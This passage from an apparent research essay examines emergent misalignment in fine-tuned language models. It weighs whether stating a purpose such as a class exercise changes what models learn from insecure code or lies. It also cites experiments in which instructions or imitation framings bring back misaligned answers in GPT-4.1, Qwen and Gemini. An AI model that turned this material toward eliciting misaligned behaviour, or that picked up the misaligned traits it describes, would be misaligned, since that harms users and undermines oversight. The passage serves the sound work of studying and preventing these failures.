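Dubiński and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent with inoculation prompting, which the company has begun to use in training its Claude models. The researchers used reinforcement learning, so their models learned from their own answers, and the models also wrote out their reasoning. Both conditions resemble the milder cases here, though the experiments with Qwen suggest that neither is a dependable safeguard.

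### A different intention or a different context

The effect of a stated purpose has two possible explanations. On the intention reading, the model infers a different intention behind the answers, so it never acquires the bad trait. On the context reading, it acquires the trait but ties it to the context in which the purpose appeared. After the demonstration for the child's mother, the apprentice might conclude that his master is honest, or that one cheats children when their mothers are watching. These conclusions would lead him to act differently only when another mother was present.

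The class-style questions recreate part of the training context, so GPT-4.1's 7.1 per cent supports the context reading. That reading is also supported by cases where an instruction brings back the bad behaviour without asking for it. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved when Dubiński and colleagues told them to be truth-seeking, and when Tan and colleagues told them that they write *secure* code. A model that had understood why the original instruction was there would not misbehave in response to these.

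Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which instructions have this effect. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad advice, with the "malicious, evil" instruction in every example. They then gave the models many other instructions and recorded each model's internal state just before it answered. The closer this state was to the average state during training, the more often the model misbehaved, with correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Similarity between the texts of the instructions predicted misbehaviour less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. These are only correlations, but they suggest that how the model represents a situation determines what counts as the same context, and a person reading the instructions might group them quite differently.

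The context reading doesn't explain everything, however. If the class request had only moved the trait into a new context, class-style questions should have brought it back at close to full strength. In GPT-4.1, 8.0 per cent of answers to these questions were misaligned, compared with 64.1 per cent in models trained without the request, and none were when the model had learned from its own code. Tan and colleagues' meaningless string is also evidence against a pure context reading. It appeared in every training example but not in the test, so it marked the training context as clearly as any instruction could. But it didn't prevent misalignment, whereas instructions that described the behaviour did.

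Evidence from inside a model weakly favours the intention reading. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B read identical text attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker. Before any harmful training, its internal states differed between the two speakers in a similar way across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this difference throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking the same number of random directions in the model's internal states had no effect. Training may therefore spread bad behaviour by changing what sort of speaker the model represents itself as being. But the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have stopped the training from working at all, not just from spreading to other behaviour.

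Nadaf also repeated the class comparison on this model. The first step of training on unrequested insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code requested for a class. The difference was about 7 per cent of the push they had in common. By the end of training, the model's answers no longer showed this difference. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of them were misaligned after training on unrequested code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after requested code. Stating the purpose had no visible benefit in this model, which was only weakly misaligned in either case.

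Each reading is probably partly right. To the extent that a stated purpose makes the answers expected, the model learns little from training on them. The model still learns whatever the purpose leaves unexplained, and may tie that to the context. This would explain why GPT-4.1 learned nothing bad from its own insecure code for a class, and why Qwen3-32B learned so much from improbable lies. It doesn't explain GPT-4.1's 11.6 per cent after training on its own lies, which should have been easy for it to predict.

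Neither reading requires the stated purpose to be true. The class examples used the same insecure code that had answered ordinary requests, and a liking for recorder solos doesn't indicate malice, but the instructions worked anyway. Stating a purpose therefore changes what a model learns without necessarily helping it find the demonstrator's principle. O'Neill may be right that the agent's own maxim fixes the correct description of an act, but whatever description comes with the examples can steer these models. A shopkeeper who really was cheating the child could mislead such a learner by saying that the mother had asked for a demonstration.

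A stated principle may also teach less when no examples come with it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models that learned a charter of good conduct from documents before their final training. For two clauses, the researchers replaced documents showing models following the clause with an equal amount of general description. The benefit for those clauses shrank in both models tested.

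### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the models in the main comparison are several generations old. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of the newer Qwen3.5-397B as well as those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its core experiment compared insecure with secure code but didn't include class requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original GPT-4o result but found that insecure code consistently produced emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Nobody seems to have repeated the class comparison on a model released in 2026.

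The closest substitute uses examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about either risky investments or extreme sports, then asked it unrelated questions. When they presented the harmful answers as documents to consult, Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. When they presented the same answers as examples of an assistant's replies, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for investments and 31.6 points higher for sports.

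Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of the investment advice. When they kept the question-and-answer form but labelled the answers as negative examples, Gemini gave no misaligned answers. When they presented the advice as documents but told Gemini to continue in the same style, 68.0 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Gemini's behaviour therefore depended on whether the prompt presented the harmful content as something to imitate, not just on the content itself. Several other leading models showed no difference between examples and documents. Because Liu and colleagues didn't train any of these models, their results can't show what a model would retain once the examples were removed from the prompt.
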